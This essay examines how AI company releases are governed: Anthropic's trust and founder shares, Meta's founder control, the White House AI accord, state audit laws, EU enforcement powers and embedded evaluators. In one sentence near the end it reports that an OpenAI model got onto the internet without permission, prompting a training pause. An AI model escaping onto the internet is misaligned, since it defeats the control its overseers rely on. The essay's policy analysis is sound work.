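Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a precaution in case the experiment went wrong. Zvi reads the structure it adopted for the share sale as letting the founders overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. Employees other than the founders receive special shares for such votes, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

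At OpenAI in 2023, the staff had no formal vote and had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees have a legal way to support their founders against the trust. Staff who care about safety could use it to defend a careful founder from incompetent trustees, but they could equally side with a popular chief executive whom the trustees had good reason to distrust. This arrangement works only if employees know why the founders and trustees disagree.

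The founders' share will eventually disappear. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that if fewer than three of the seven founders remain eligible for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. This will be little help with the next few years of releases, because all seven founders will probably still be there.

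### Can founder control protect caution?

In the disputed release, founder control is a problem because the founder wants to launch. If the founder instead wanted to spend another three months testing, shareholders furious about the lost sales could elect directors to replace the chief executive at an ordinary company, but not at Anthropic or Meta.

Anthropic makes this argument for its own structure. It told investors that its leaders might make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise would be harder for a chief executive to keep if shareholders could easily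 remove them.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. Each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so each would keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal motive for a quick launch but doesn't remove it. It may also give them a more respectable reason to launch quickly, since a higher share price means more money for the causes they support.

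Founder control protects whatever the founder wants to do, so it is a safeguard only if the founder is already careful. Meta's history is a serious objection to relying on it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the issue at annual meetings and that Meta had resisted them. Some investors wanted more caution, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore them.

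A company could avoid some of this by treating delays and releases differently. The founder could delay any model without shareholders being able to interfere, but could release one only with the consent of somebody the founder can't remove. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to providing that check on releases. Anthropic's founders have most of the freedom to delay, but no separate body there has to approve a release.

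### What can outsiders enforce?

Several outside checks could bring the safety staff's objection to somebody's attention. Few of them have legal force yet.

| Check | Binding on AI companies? | In force in December 2026? | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Signed in September, with auditors due by 31 December | Too early to judge |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Audits start in 2028 | No |
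| California's SB 813 and auditor registry | No, as proposed in 2025 | No | No |
| European Union's powers over general-purpose models | Yes | Since August 2026 | No fine or recall publicly known |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Trial review at OpenAI, without full access |

Trump signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no legal duties.

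The board committee could make a real difference to the disputed release, because the internal team and the auditors would report to it. Directors at Meta or SpaceX would find it harder to claim they hadn't been told, though they would still depend on Zuckerberg or Musk for their seats.

The auditors are to check only whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", in the wording reprinted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls that work as designed could pass. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no standard way of testing, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the question of who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her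 firm sells this kind of work and could gain from stricter rules, but the problem is real, since an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

The accord's signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law later. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order on government scrutiny of unreleased models, and describes the September approach as a move towards lighter regulation. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

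State laws on audits will come too late for any model released in 2026 or 2027. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but only from 2028. In California, SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that would check AI companies. A company that chose to take part and passed would have gained some protection from lawsuits. A separate proposal would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, so that the public could see who they were and report misconduct. That would address part of Desai's question, but it wouldn't require a company to hire an auditor or follow the auditor's advice.

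The European Union has much stronger powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

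The Commission could therefore act against the disputed model if the safety staff's warning reached it, even if the founder held every vote in the company. But it would probably act after the release, because the developer doesn't need a licence to launch. The company could also release the model only outside Europe. The Commission's restraint so far is weak evidence of how it will use these powers, because it has had them for only four months and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

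Embedded evaluators could learn of the safety staff's objection sooner than any of the others, because the employee-level access that Amodei proposed would let them read it before the launch. But they would have no veto. If the chief executive went ahead anyway, their main recourse would be to tell somebody, and how effective that was would depend on what their contracts let them reveal.

None of these American arrangements gives an official the right of entry that federal inspectors had at Theranos.

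### Should the world trust the companies?

Altman argued at a conference in San Francisco in September 2026 that the world has to trust companies like his to do the right thing. According to the Hungarian news site 444, relaying a BBC report, he conceded that people are right to be afraid and that seeing how AI could go wrong takes less imagination than it once did. He was confident that the industry would keep safety well ahead of capabilities, and said the companies would slow down or stop if it failed. At the same event, Huang argued that the industry needs no new laws.

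There is a reasonable case for this, because the companies' staff know far more about unreleased models than any official does and can stop a training run the same day, while a legislature may need years to pass a law. Altman could also point out that his own company, OpenAI, paused training of its most capable models later that month, although it did so after a model had got onto the internet without permission. The pause supports his claim that the companies will stop when something goes wrong, but not his claim that safety will stay ahead.

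Luise Freese, who writes about AI, argues the opposite in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character* (2026): "Good governance begins where we stop needing good people to be in charge." She writes that nobody relies on a food company's chief executive having strong personal feelings about salmonella, and that a careful founder can leave, change their mind or come under new financial pressure. Anthropic's promise to pause is a good example, since the company dropped it under the same chief executive who had made it.

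Her comparison with food is weak because experts don't agree on a test for whether a frontier model is safe to release. An inspector can test chicken for salmonella, and everybody agrees on what a bad result is. An AI regulator would have to use judgment too, and could approve an unsafe model or block a safe one. Rules also don't remove the need for honest people such as Murati, who by her account checked what Altman had told her about a safety review.

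But Freese doesn't need a perfect test. It would help a great deal if the person judging the evidence on the disputed release had no stake in the launch and couldn't be fired for saying no. To accept Altman's argument, the public has to trust the judgment of executives on a question where executives have more to gain from one answer and outsiders often can't see the evidence. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press after Musk's lawsuit that AI's future still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures", according to the Los Angeles Times.

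Altman could make his case easier to believe by letting outsiders test it. OpenAI's safety committee already has the power to stop him, and it could publish how often it has reviewed a model, how often staff have objected, and what it did about the objections.
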